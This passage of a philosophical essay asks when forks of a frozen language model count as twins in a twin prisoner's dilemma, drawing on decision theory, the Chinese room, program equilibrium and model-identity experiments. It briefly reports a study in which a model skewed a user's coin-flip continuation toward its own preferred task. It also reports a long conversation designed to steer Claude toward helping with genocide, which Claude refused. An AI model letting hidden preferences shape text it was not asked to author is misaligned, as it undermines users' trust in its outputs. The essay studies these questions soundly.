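In a comment on the critique, Dai points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, its input differs from that of an agent who sees one, and a policy can specify a different choice for each input: "left" if there is no bomb, "right" if there is. The simulation then chooses left, so the predictor leaves the left box empty. An agent who does see a bomb has encountered the predictor's one mistake in a trillion trillion, and under UDT she takes the right box.

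If the simulation sees a bomb too, the same entry covers both the agent and the simulation. An entry of "right" costs $100 almost every time. An entry of "left" is free except in the rare case where it kills her, so by the prior it is better unless dying is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. The agent also can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Dai says that a selfish person might still take the right box, reasoning that her choice matters to her only if she is real. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness because it assigns value to whole histories of the world, without marking anyone in them as "me". Dai writes that it "essentially forces an agent to be altruistic to its copies". Forks that rank policies only by their own payoffs are selfish in the way UDT rules out.

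The predictor simulates the same agent in both versions of the story, but changing only the simulation's input reverses UDT's advice. By the same reasoning, two forks with identical weights aren't necessarily twins, because their choices also depend on which entries of the policy their memories select and on whether those entries ought to match.

MacAskill's further objection concerns memory directly. Suppose a person's prior was that she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He argues that if she chooses by her prior, she will wrongly pick avocado. Abram Demski, who has worked on UDT, replies that the prior evaluates policies, and the best policy is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Under that policy, her memory of the tasting leads her to choose hummus. This answers the objection and shows that an updateless agent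 can learn from her notes in the ordinary way. But in the Bomb case, Demski accepts the consequence. He compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took an excellent bet and happened to lose.

### The shared-interpreter objection

Two systems can share a fixed part without sharing a decision procedure. For example, a Python program that always cooperates and one that always defects can run on the same interpreter, but a program playing against the defector shouldn't cooperate just because they both run on Python.

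The objection also applies to forks because a frozen model can act as an interpreter for text in its context. A fork with the note "always cooperate" and a fork with the note "always defect" may be more like the two programs than like twins. Networks with random weights can also run any program given suitable codes, so a shared network may contribute very little to the decision.

A defender of the view can point out that a trained model brings much more to a decision than a Python interpreter does. Its weights hold its knowledge of games and people and its habits of reasoning, and a few pages of notes usually add little to this. That is probably true of most agents today, but it makes whether two agents run the same procedure a matter of degree, because the decision depends less on the weights as the notes get longer and more directive.

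Appealing to policies does not remove the difficulty. With deterministic decoding, W is a fixed mapping from contexts to answers, so all its forks follow one policy. But Python is also a fixed mapping, from programs and their inputs to results, and the two programs above both follow it. The argument for cooperation assumed that someone had compared the possible mappings and chosen the best, so the mere existence of a shared mapping gives the forks no reason to cooperate.

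A trained network doesn't have to make any such comparison. Training adjusts all of its answers through the same weights, but that doesn't guarantee that W(m₁, d) and W(m₂, d) are the best pair of answers to the twin dilemma. A full comparison is far beyond any machine. *UDT1.01* calculates that the number of policies grows double-exponentially with the length of the agent's history. A memory of only 100 yes-or-no entries can take about 10³⁰ forms, so if the agent chooses between two actions for each form, the number of policies is 2 raised to the power of about 10³⁰. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that even maximising over all possible actions is unrealistic. They study ideal agents because they expect limited ones to have similar strengths and weaknesses. That expectation is plausible for an agent that approximates FDT, but a network that has learned to continue text may not be approximating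 any decision theory.

### Sharing the choice of policy

The best reply to the Python objection is that twins must share the *choosing* of the policy. In McAllister's version of UDT, the agent does this by calculating f* before it uses any input. The Python interpreter does not calculate f*. Any choosing happens in the programs it runs, and these two programs do none. If both programs calculated f* from the same prior and the same values, they would share the choosing, even if they ran on different interpreters.

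According to the reply, a fork's memory counts as input if it only selects an entry in a policy that the network would have chosen anyway, and as part of the procedure if it changes which policy the network chooses. Memory is input in Dai's algorithm by design, because the code contains the algorithm's preferences and its list of possible worlds. It may not be for an agent that keeps its goals in a persona file, as the agents in *SemaClaw* do. Two forks with identical weights but different goals in their files would rank the policies differently.

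An experimenter could test this by asking each fork what all copies of the model should do in the dilemma, whatever their notes contain, then swapping the forks' memories and asking again. If the recommended policy stays the same and the forks act on it, the choice probably comes from their shared weights. Stating the same policy would be weak evidence by itself, since a model can state a sensible policy and then follow a note that contradicts it.

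### The four pairs

In pair 1, where the notes differ only about the weather, the forks count as twins. The weather doesn't affect the payoffs, so the best policy gives the same answer for both notes. If the note about rain changed W's answer, the forks would still have the same weights, but we would have reason to doubt that W had chosen a policy at all.

Pair 2 shows that forks can share a procedure and rightly act differently. The first fork believes that it is playing a copy, and the second believes that it is playing an unrelated program that usually defects. The second fork's best choice depends on how often the notes behind such beliefs are wrong. Suppose its note is either false, and the two forks are playing each other, or true, and it faces the unrelated program. If the first fork cooperates, cooperation by the second raises the average payoff by $499,500 when the note is false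 and lowers it by $1,000 when it is true. The second fork should therefore cooperate if the prior probability of a false note is above about one in 500. If notes are more reliable than that, it should defect, and the first fork will occasionally cooperate with a copy that defects and get nothing.

If the weights alone are the procedure, the forks in pair 3 share it, and "always defect" is part of the input. Whether the forks meet the condition about choosing depends on how W responds to that rule. If W chose a policy for this dilemma alone, it would cooperate whether or not its memory contained the rule, because obeying the rule in one fork and cooperating in the other is worth only $500,500 on average. The forks would then be twins. If W simply obeys the rule, the note determines one fork's choice, and the other fork has no reason to treat it as a twin.

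Pair 4 has the same memory and different weights, so on the simple view W and W′ run different procedures. They would do so even if the operator had changed only one weight, by too little to affect any answer. That is hard to accept, and the reply about choosing gives a reason to reject it, because two different networks could choose the same policy in the same way. Dai's theory already allows for this. If another program S′ always gives the same output as S for the same input, an agent running S must take into account that its choice also fixes the output of S′.

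## The view that weights and memory together are the procedure

On the second view, a fork's decision procedure is the pair (W, m), its weights and memory together, and only the dilemma's text d is input. Two forks with different memories then run different procedures, like two programs on Turing's universal machine. This view is a natural response if sharing an interpreter is not enough to make two agents twins, because it counts the program as well.

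### Programs and processors

The way we think about ordinary computers supports this view. Suppose two laptops have the same processor, but one runs a chess engine and the other a payroll program. If the payroll program pays someone twice, its programmers look for the fault in the program and don't expect the chess engine to share it. Knowing only which processor the chess engine runs on also wouldn't let an opponent predict its moves.

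Predicting a fork also requires both its weights and its memory. A predictor who copied W but left the memory empty would simulate a different player, and in pair 3 she could easily miss a defection caused by the note.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, make a similar argument about reputation. They describe an agent as an assemblage of changeable parts, including the model, system prompt, tools and external memory, and point out that changing any part may change the agent's behaviour. One combination's good record is therefore weak evidence of how another will behave. Their subject is trust, but a player in the twin dilemma has the same practical problem as a customer choosing an agent, since both need to know what a particular combination will do.

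However, the comparison with ordinary computers supports only part of the view. Two people writing different letters in the same word processor are using one program on two documents. The comparison is therefore a reason to include in the procedure any part of a fork's memory that works as a program, but a note about rain looks more like a document. A strict version of the view, on which every token of memory belongs to the procedure, needs a further argument.

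Proponents of this view also have to specify which memory they mean. An agent may store thousands of notes, but only those that the software places in the context can affect the next answer. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, therefore locate an agent's operative identity in the tokens the network is processing at that moment. In one of their examples, an agent's name, role and safety constraint enter its state at different steps, and no step contains all three. Such an agent could correctly answer a question about each item and still make a decision when the constraint is not in its state. The program in (W, m) must then be the text loaded for the decision, not the whole file. Two forks with identical files could run different programs if their software retrieved different passages.

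### The Chinese room

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to attribute what a computer does to the machine or to the program. The best-known case is in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to look up which Chinese symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. The man acts as the processor, and the book is his program. Searle argues that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because the man runs this one and understands no Chinese.

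According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. In Searle's main answer, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. Searle argues that the system then contains nothing that isn't in the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so the system doesn't either.

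The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separately discusses the "virtual mind reply", which holds that any understanding would belong to a further agent, distinct from both the man and the physical system, that exists because the program is running. In support, the philosopher David Cole imagines a man who follows two programs, one for answering questions in Chinese and one for Korean. The two sets of answers could express different memories, opinions and tastes. They can't both describe the man, and perhaps neither does. If there are any minds behind the answers, there are two, and the man is neither of them.

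Forks of a frozen model resemble Cole's case. The weights W correspond to the man, and the two memories correspond to the two books. The forks may give opposite answers to the same dilemma.

Searle's answer to the systems reply applies here. A man who had memorised both books would have both supposed minds inside him and would still understand neither language. In a letter quoted by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in The New York Review of Books, Searle insisted that the man with his bits of paper is no different from the man alone, because paper adds nothing to the powers of his brain. Dennett answered that nobody had claimed it did, since the systems reply attributes understanding to the larger system and not to the man. Searle also distinguished simulating a thing from producing it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so a simulated speaker of Chinese need not understand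 Chinese.

These answers are much weaker against the claim about decision procedures. Searle accepts that the man carries out the program, and the book determines which symbols he passes back whether or not anyone understands them. The comparison with rain doesn't help Searle either, because if a simulated player outputs "defect" and the software enters this in the game, the player has defected and the payoffs follow. One can therefore agree with Searle about minds and still hold that forks with different books run different procedures.

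The comparison's weak point is how little the man contributes. He follows the book exactly and has no opinions about the conversation, so he is more like a Python interpreter than a trained model. A fork is closer to a fluent Chinese speaker who receives a page of advice before answering, and how much that page determines the answer depends on the speaker.

### Characters that a network models

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, give an account of language models in *The Persona Selection Model* that is close to the virtual mind reply. During pre-training, a network learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters by learning to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training, which then turns the network into an assistant, refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. According to Marks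 and colleagues, we can largely understand an AI assistant's behaviour through this character's traits, much as we understand a character in a novel.

In one of their examples, a pre-trained network continues a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job, so he writes her a lukewarm reference. The same weights produce Linda's trust and David's betrayal, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the two characters share a decision procedure.

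Context alone can also make a network act as an assistant. Before post-training became standard, researchers could do this by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant ahead of a user's question. Marks and colleagues also discuss "persona vectors", patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Training data, system prompts and examples in the context can all strengthen or weaken these patterns. If a sentence in memory and a round of training act on the same internal pattern, it is hard to justify calling only the training a change of procedure.

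In current assistants, however, most of the character comes from post-training, which changes the weights, so forks share that part before either has any notes. A note may also merely select something the weights already contain. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of German answers. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The behaviour came from the weights, with little more than a name supplied in context. The length of a note is therefore a poor guide to how much of the procedure it contains.

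Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, according to the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine and only the characters pursue goals. This fits the claim that forks with different characters run different procedures. At the other extreme, according to the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. In that case, the same underlying agent would be making the decisions in every fork, even if the characters differed.

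One of their experiments shows that preferences can affect text outside the character's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a *user* flips a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a harmless dice problem, which the model had preferred in earlier tests, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. When continuing the user's message, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants of the test, it generally favoured the outcome it preferred, while the pre-trained network it came from typically gave each outcome about 50 per cent. A pure interpreter would have no such preference. Forks with very different notes might still share such a preference through their weights, and it could affect how they play the dilemma.

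### A prisoner's dilemma with altered memories

Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested how memory affects a model's choices in a repeated game in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, each played 20 rounds against a script that always defected. Some agents saw the history of the game in their prompts and others saw none. Some also wrote a reflection on the game as they played, and it stayed in their later prompts.

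After 14 rounds, the software altered the record of the game in one of three ways or, in a control condition, left it unchanged. The experiment produced 3,840 choices in 48 runs. The table shows how much the rate of cooperation changed, in percentage points, from the first 14 rounds to the last six.

| Change to the record | All agents | Agents that saw the history |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −5.4 | −10.0 |
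| Opponent's defections removed | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Only the last 3 rounds kept | −4.4 | −7.0 |
| Only the last 7 rounds kept | −7.0 | −9.2 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence of defection made cooperation collapse further. Their figures don't support this, because cooperation fell by about as much when nobody altered the record. Among the agents that saw the history, cooperation fell furthest in the control group. Each condition has only 288 choices from the last six rounds, so differences of one or two points between conditions could easily be chance. Monoli and colleagues also describe keeping seven rounds as the most severe erasure, although keeping three removes more.

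The stronger evidence that memory matters comes from the rounds before the alteration. Agents that saw the history cooperated in 16.8 per cent of these rounds, against 34.4 per cent for those that did not. But in the first round, when there was nothing to remember, every agent in the first group cooperated, while cooperation in the second group stayed between 25 and 42 per cent throughout. The two groups' prompts probably differed in something besides the history, so it is safer to compare the first group with itself across rounds. In the control condition, its rate of cooperation fell from 100 per cent in the first round to 4 per cent in the second, after a single recorded defection.

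This large drop doesn't show that the agents changed their procedure. Tit-for-tat, a fixed program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, would also have gone from cooperation to defection after one round. The first two views both predict that a different m can change W(m, d). They disagree about whether that is a change of input or of procedure, and the choices alone can't settle that.

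After the alteration, a tit-for-tat player would have started cooperating again because its record no longer contained any defections, but the agents' cooperation did not recover. Monoli and colleagues suggest that the agents' written reflections were responsible. An agent might have written earlier that it had to defect to protect itself, and this conclusion stayed in the prompt after the facts behind it had been removed. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that an agent can turn facts in its memory into a rule for itself. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.7 among those that didn't. But the control group showed almost the same gap, 7.8 points against 2.9, so the experiment doesn't establish that the reflections prevented a recovery.

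The choice of model made a bigger difference than access to the history. Before the alteration, under the same mix of conditions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 45.7 per cent of rounds and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 4.3 per cent. Memory alone can't be the procedure if changing the network changes the cooperation rate so much.

### Models' descriptions of themselves

Researchers have also asked models which part of the system they identify with. In the "Artificial Self" experiments, they used a system prompt to assign a model one of six identities: the current conversation, the weights, all the instances running at once, the family of models across versions, the character, or the "scaffolded system" of model, memory, tools and social setting. The model then rated a switch to each of the other identities on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers tested 13 models from six companies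 and repeated each combination about ten times.

When the prompt identified the model only by name and as an AI assistant, 11 of the 13 models rated the character highest. Ratings of the scaffolded system, which is closest to the second view, varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 4.3 and the weights 2.6, while GPT-5.2 gave it a very low rating. But when a prompt assigned any of the six identities, models chose that identity first in 75 to 96 per cent of trials.

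A follow-up gave five models identity prompts with deliberate contradictions. In 36 of 48 setups, models still gave their own contradictory identity the highest average rating. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 did this in every setup, and the stronger Claude models did it far less often.

These answers are weak evidence about how the models make decisions. A model's rating of an identity is itself an output of W in a particular context, and companies train their models to talk about themselves in certain ways. A model might rate the character highest and still defect because of one line in its notes.

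### An agent that changed models

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and people mostly read. In January 2026, a post there under the name Pith described an agent's move from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Specter (2026), in *The Same River Twice*, quotes the post's description of how the operator swapped the API key, the credential that gives software access to a model. The agent kept its name and memories but ran on entirely different weights. The post compared this to waking up in a different body and said that Pith's answers still came, but "through different vocal cords".

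*AI identity is not tied to its model* takes such posts as evidence that agents identify with their context more than with their weights, but they are poor evidence even of that. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* warns that a person may be behind any especially interesting post, and the site's design let people post in an agent's name. The article also asks how Pith could know that Kimi was "sharper, faster", since Pith might have read someone's description of Kimi. Even if the post is genuine, any capable model given pages of notes about Pith would probably write as Pith.

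In a comment on *AI identity is not tied to its model*, a reader argues that context changes which actions are useful to a model but not its values. One Moltbook agent spent its time spreading hadiths, the sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. Its values might have changed, or it might only have been going along with what its user seemed to want. The commenter's better evidence is a long conversation designed to lead Claude Opus towards helping with genocide. Claude refused, although complying would have been the natural continuation of the text. If this is typical, the weights set limits that notes don't easily override. But cooperating and defecting in the twin dilemma are both well within those limits, so the notes could still determine which one an agent chooses.

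Pith's case also raises the question of whether a text stays the same program when a different interpreter runs it. A Python program does, because the language is defined independently of any one interpreter. If two interpreters give different results where the definition allows only one, at least one has a bug. English notes have no such definition for language models, so "Be careful with strangers" could lead Claude to cooperate and Kimi to defect without either malfunctioning.

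The researchers who made Llama 4 simulate a universal machine could avoid this problem because they had a complete list of rules, which gave them a standard for saying that Llama 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro ran the same program, even with different prompts. No such list exists for Pith's notes, which specify a definite procedure only in combination with a network. This is the best argument for counting the weights and the memory together. It also means that Pith on Kimi runs a different procedure from Pith on Claude, even if the voice sounds familiar.

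### The first unshared sentence

If every token of memory is part of the procedure, forks of an agent run the same procedure only while their memories are identical. Two forks that start with the same memory would run different procedures as soon as only one of them recorded a customer's complaint about a late parcel.

The same rule implies that an agent and its future self run different procedures, so the FDT agent would again lose her reason to go to the gym. It might also imply that the procedure changes partway through a single answer, because every new token changes the context. A defender can reply that the program is the text present at the start, and that the answer so far is a record of the run, like the changing part of Turing's tape. That is reasonable, but then some of the context isn't part of the program, and the defender has to explain why a note about rain should be part of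 it.

Even if twinship comes in degrees, the amount of text that two forks' memories share doesn't measure how close they are to being twins. Forks with nearly identical memories may choose differently because one memory has an added sentence, "always defect", and forks whose memories differ by a thousand notes about the weather may still choose the same way.

### Exact copies and proofs

Game theorists have studied how programs can cooperate when they can read each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered games in which each player submits a program to play on their behalf, and each program receives the other's text as input. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

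With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, each player gets $1,000,000 if both submit this program. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and she gets at most $1,000, so neither gains by changing her program alone. Two players can thus cooperate in a single game without trusting each other or having any theory of what makes programs alike, because the programs only compare text.

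This cooperation is very fragile because the programs' texts must match exactly. If one player adds a comment saying "written on Tuesday", both programs defect and each player loses $999,000, even though the computer ignores comments when it runs a program. Forks that compared their full memories would likewise defect if only one had a note about rain, so that test is too strict. Comparing only their weights would be too lenient, because a fork could cooperate with one that held and obeyed the rule "always defect", and get nothing.

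Barasz, Christiano and colleagues found a sturdier method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

Two FairBots seem to face a circle, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Write □ for "it is provable that", and let A and B be the statements that the first and second FairBot cooperate:

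A ↔ □B

B ↔ □A

Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, each program's cooperation would be provable, so both would find their proofs and cooperate, making P true. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, written □P → P, where □P means that P is provable. By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic proves □P → P, it also proves P. There is therefore a proof that both cooperate, and each FairBot, given enough time to search, finds a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperates itself.

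This argument depends only on what the programs do, so the two FairBots could have different comments or even be written in different programming languages. FairBot is also safe against defectors as long as arithmetic proves no falsehoods, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate.

Programs can cooperate in this way even when their policies differ. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn $1,000 more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, and FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, even though they treat the program that always cooperates differently.

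Nobody can yet prove in this way how a large language model will answer a dilemma, so forks can't simply imitate FairBot. But the result removes one motive for the strict view, because it shows that agents don't need identical programs to cooperate reliably without communicating. FairBot needs a logical connection between the two choices, which can hold even when the programs' text differs in many ways.

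### The four pairs

On the strict version of the view, none of the four pairs are twins.

On this view, the note about rain makes the forks in pair 1 run different procedures. If each fork therefore treats the other's choice as independent of its own, both defect and get $1,000 when they could have had $1,000,000. The note is irrelevant to the game, so this is a serious objection to counting every token as part of the procedure.

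On this view, the forks in pair 2 also run different procedures, because one believes it is playing a copy and the other expects a habitual defector. The view then implies that every new piece of evidence, such as a draw from Dai's urn, gives an agent a new procedure, and this is hard to accept.

Pair 3 supports this view best. If W obeys the rule "always defect", the fork with that rule in memory works differently from the fork without it, so the fork without it should not expect the other to match its cooperation. Someone looking only at the weights would miss this difference. But if W ignores the rule, the strict view still counts the forks as running different procedures, although they decide in the same way. A looser version could count only the part of memory that affects the decision, but it would need a test for which part that is.

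In pair 4, the agents have the same memory m but different weights, W and W′, so on this view they aren't twins either. This is right if the two networks interpret the notes in memory differently, as Claude and Kimi might with Pith's. It is less convincing if the memory contains a clear rule that both networks follow exactly, like two computers running the same program.

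## The view that only the function computed for the decision matters

On the third view, two agents are twins for a dilemma if they compute the same function for it, whatever weights and notes they use. Similarly, calculators of different designs show the same sum, and FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate.

### What the argument for cooperation needs

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes an FDT agent who expects her twin to match her because the twin runs her algorithm, or a close approximation of it. Soares and Levinstein also write that the twin computes the same "procedure", and that instances of one "function" always change together. We can't treat these words as synonyms for forks, because two systems can compute the same function by different algorithms.

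Their argument depends only on the function, because instances that compute the same function give the same output for the same input, however they compute it. Forks know different things, so to apply the argument to them we have to decide which of those differences count as differences in input.

Correlation alone between the forks' choices would not be enough, as another of their cases shows. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential theorist pays. An FDT agent refuses, because her decision affects whether she gets such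 letters but not whether the house has termites.

Soares and Levinstein therefore want a link under which, if the agent's function gave a different answer, her twin's would too. They concede that nobody has a full theory of such conditional statements, or of how similar two algorithms must be for the link to hold.

### Programs, algorithms and functions

Computer scientists distinguish three levels at which two computations can be the same, which are the function, the algorithm and the program. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) illustrates them with sorting. Mergesort divides a list in two, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and repeats this within each group. Both turn any list into the same sorted list, so they are different algorithms for the same function.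 Each algorithm can also be written as many programs, which may differ in small ways and still be "essentially the same".

An algorithm could be defined as a class of programs that are essentially the same, but people disagree about which programs belong together. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes. At one extreme, no two programs are essentially the same, so each program is its own algorithm. This resembles the strict view that every token of a fork's memory is part of its procedure. At the other, two programs are essentially the same if they perform the same operation, which is close to the view that only the function matters.

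Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule between these extremes captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two numbers. One version uses remainders. For 30 and 12, it divides 30 by 12, which leaves 6, then divides 12 by 6, which leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Another version, closer to what Euclid wrote, subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. It computes 30 − 12 = 18, 18 − 12 = 6 and 12 − 6 = 6, which leaves 6 and 6, so the answer is again 6.

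Whether these two versions are the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The first finds a remainder in one step, while the second takes several. But if a programmer writes both for a Turing machine that represents each number as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, and the two versions no longer differ.

Blass and colleagues add that whether two algorithms are the same can depend on what someone wants them for. They also argue that a series of tiny changes can turn one algorithm into a quite different one, with no obvious place where the first ends and the second begins. If twins had to share an algorithm, deciding which agents are twins would raise the same problems.

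Comparing functions seems to avoid this problem. Two programs are extensionally equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set, even if they reach it by different steps. Once we have chosen the set, this definition settles whether the programs are equivalent over it.

For forks, the hard part is choosing the set of inputs, because that choice determines whether they compute the same function. If the inputs are pairs of a memory and a dilemma, all forks of W compute the same function, as on the view that the weights are the procedure. If the inputs are dilemmas alone, W with memory m₁ and W with memory m₂ may compute different functions. If the only input is the dilemma at hand, computing the same function just means giving the same answer.

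### What can be checked

Even with a definite set of inputs, no general method can tell whether two programs are extensionally equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on the function a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

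No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Let T be any program and x any input. Let P be a program that ignores its input, runs T on x, and prints "cooperate" if T stops. Let Q be a program that always prints "cooperate". P and Q compute the same function exactly when T stops on x. An algorithm that could check equivalence for every pair could therefore decide whether any program stops on any input, which Turing proved impossible.

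Forks are easier to compare than arbitrary programs. If the operator limits the length of their contexts and answers, every run stops, so an experimenter can give both forks the same dilemma and compare the results. Rice's theorem does not prevent her from testing every possible text in principle, but there are too many to try. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens.

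She could instead draw dilemmas at random from a large collection. If two forks agree on all 1,000 that she draws, she can be about 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3 per cent of the collection. This is useful evidence only about the kinds of dilemmas the collection includes.

A player is in a worse position than the experimenter, because if each fork tried to settle its choice by first running the other, neither would ever finish. Players usually have to predict each other from what they know about how the other works. Some critics of FDT in online discussions use this against the view that only the function matters. They argue that we learn about another agent by forming guesses about its method, and that a bare list of inputs and outputs gives us no way to extend those guesses to a new case. This objection concerns how an agent could find out that it has a twin,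 so it doesn't show that twins must share a method, but it does explain why the discussion keeps returning to the algorithm.

### Keeping only what bears on the decision

We can make the view more exact by splitting the work that W does into two stages:

W(m, d) = g(h(m), d)

The function h reduces the memory m to the parts that bear on the decision, and g takes this summary and the dilemma d and returns a choice. Two forks with memories m₁ and m₂ are twins for d when h(m₁) = h(m₂), because g then receives the same inputs in both. For example, h should discard a note about rain but keep a rule that the network obeys.

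Suppose that only two facts about a memory matter, so that h(m) consists of two bits. The first records whether the memory contains the rule "always defect in such games". The second records whether the notes describe the other player as a trustworthy copy or a habitual defector. Suppose also that W defects if the memory contains the rule, and otherwise cooperates only if the notes describe the other player as a trustworthy copy.

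| Rule in memory | Other player trusted | Choice in the twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Cooperate |
| No | No | Defect |
| Yes | Yes | Defect |
| Yes | No | Defect |

Thousands of different memories could fall into the first row. Any two forks in that row are twins, even if their notes share almost no sentences.

The second bit affects the choice only if the rule is absent, so h can't simply be a list of relevant notes. Blass and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A program arranges 63 yes-or-no entries as a tree. It looks up one entry, uses the answer to decide which to look up next, and produces its output after six lookups. Each run leaves 57 entries unread, but which 57 depends on the contents of the six it reads. A fork's memory could work like this, with one note determining whether the network uses another.

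### Agreement by coincidence

The definition has a serious flaw, because the equation alone does not limit how much of the decision h can compute. For a fixed dilemma d, let h(m) be the final choice W(m, d), and let g return whatever choice it receives. The equation still holds, but any two forks that make the same choice now have the same h(m). The last three rows of the table would form a single class. A fork that defects because of a rule would be the twin of one that defects out of distrust, even though removing the rule from the first would not affect the second.

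Alternatively, h could leave the memory unchanged, with g as the whole network. Two forks would then be twins only when their memories are identical, which is the strict view again. The equation allows every standard from that view to mere agreement, so the restriction on h has to determine which forks count as twins.

The restriction should rule out agreement by luck. A broken calculator that displays 7336 whatever keys are pressed agrees with a working one on 6288 + 1048, but anyone can expose the fault by entering a sum with a different answer. We can test forks in the same way by requiring one h to work for a whole range of dilemmas. Since h receives the memory but not the dilemma, it can no longer output a choice made for one particular case.

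Two further questions distinguish all four rows of the table. The first is the twin dilemma again, but the forks have proof that the other player is an exact copy with the same notes. The second is whether they would lend the other player money.

| Rule in memory | Other player trusted | Twin dilemma | Dilemma with proof | Request for a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Cooperate | Cooperate | Lend |
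| No | No | Defect | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Defect | Defect | Lend |
| Yes | No | Defect | Defect | Refuse |

For any set of questions, the coarsest h that works puts two memories in the same class exactly when they lead to the same answer to every question in the set. Two agents are then twins exactly when they are extensionally equivalent over that set. Chance agreement becomes less likely as the set grows. Two agents that answered by tossing coins would agree on all of 20 two-option questions only about once in a million attempts.

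But a larger set of questions isn't always better. If it includes "Did it rain on Tuesday?", the forks in pair 1 give different answers and no longer count as twins. The set should vary the payoffs and the other player but leave out questions about the weather, which is a judgement about what matters in a prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, whether two algorithms are the same can depend on what we want them for. On this view, the vagueness is in the choice of questions instead of the algorithm.

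A second restriction could require h only to summarise the memory and g to compare the options. When h returned the final choice, g only repeated it, so the forks shared nothing at the stage where their reasons made a difference. The restriction is the same as requiring twins to share the choosing of a policy, but applied to a single dilemma. An experimenter can't tell from outputs whether two forks meet it, because every way of splitting W into h and g gives the same outputs. The experimenter would have to find the internal state that carries the summary and copy it from one fork into the other. If the second fork then chose as the first would have, even after changes to the payoffs, that would be good evidence that they share g.

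Together the two restrictions rule out the obvious coincidences. The second also makes the view less distinctive, because it concerns how the network works as well as which function it computes.

### Random numbers as another input

So far the forks have used deterministic decoding. In practice the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the network assigns. We can treat the random numbers as one more input, s:

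W(m, d, s) = g(h(m), d, s)

Two copies with the same memory, dilemma and random numbers give the same answer. If only the random numbers differ, the copies may choose differently, but both cooperate with the same probability p.

Soares and Levinstein's Random Coin case shows the effect of an input that the other side lacks. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo, by running a copy or near copy of her procedure, and he will be waiting in that city. She can spend $1 on a coin whose result even Death can't predict. Using it raises her chance of survival from zero to one half, because Death has her procedure but not the coin's result.

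When copies have different random numbers, the best probability p of choosing an action depends on the payoffs. In the twin dilemma, two players who independently cooperate with the same probability p each expect $1,000 + $999,000 × p, so p should be 1. Such copies can be called twins if their function returns a probability, because they share that output. If it returns an action, the random numbers are part of its input, so the copies have different inputs, like forks with different notes.

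### Training Kimi against its copies

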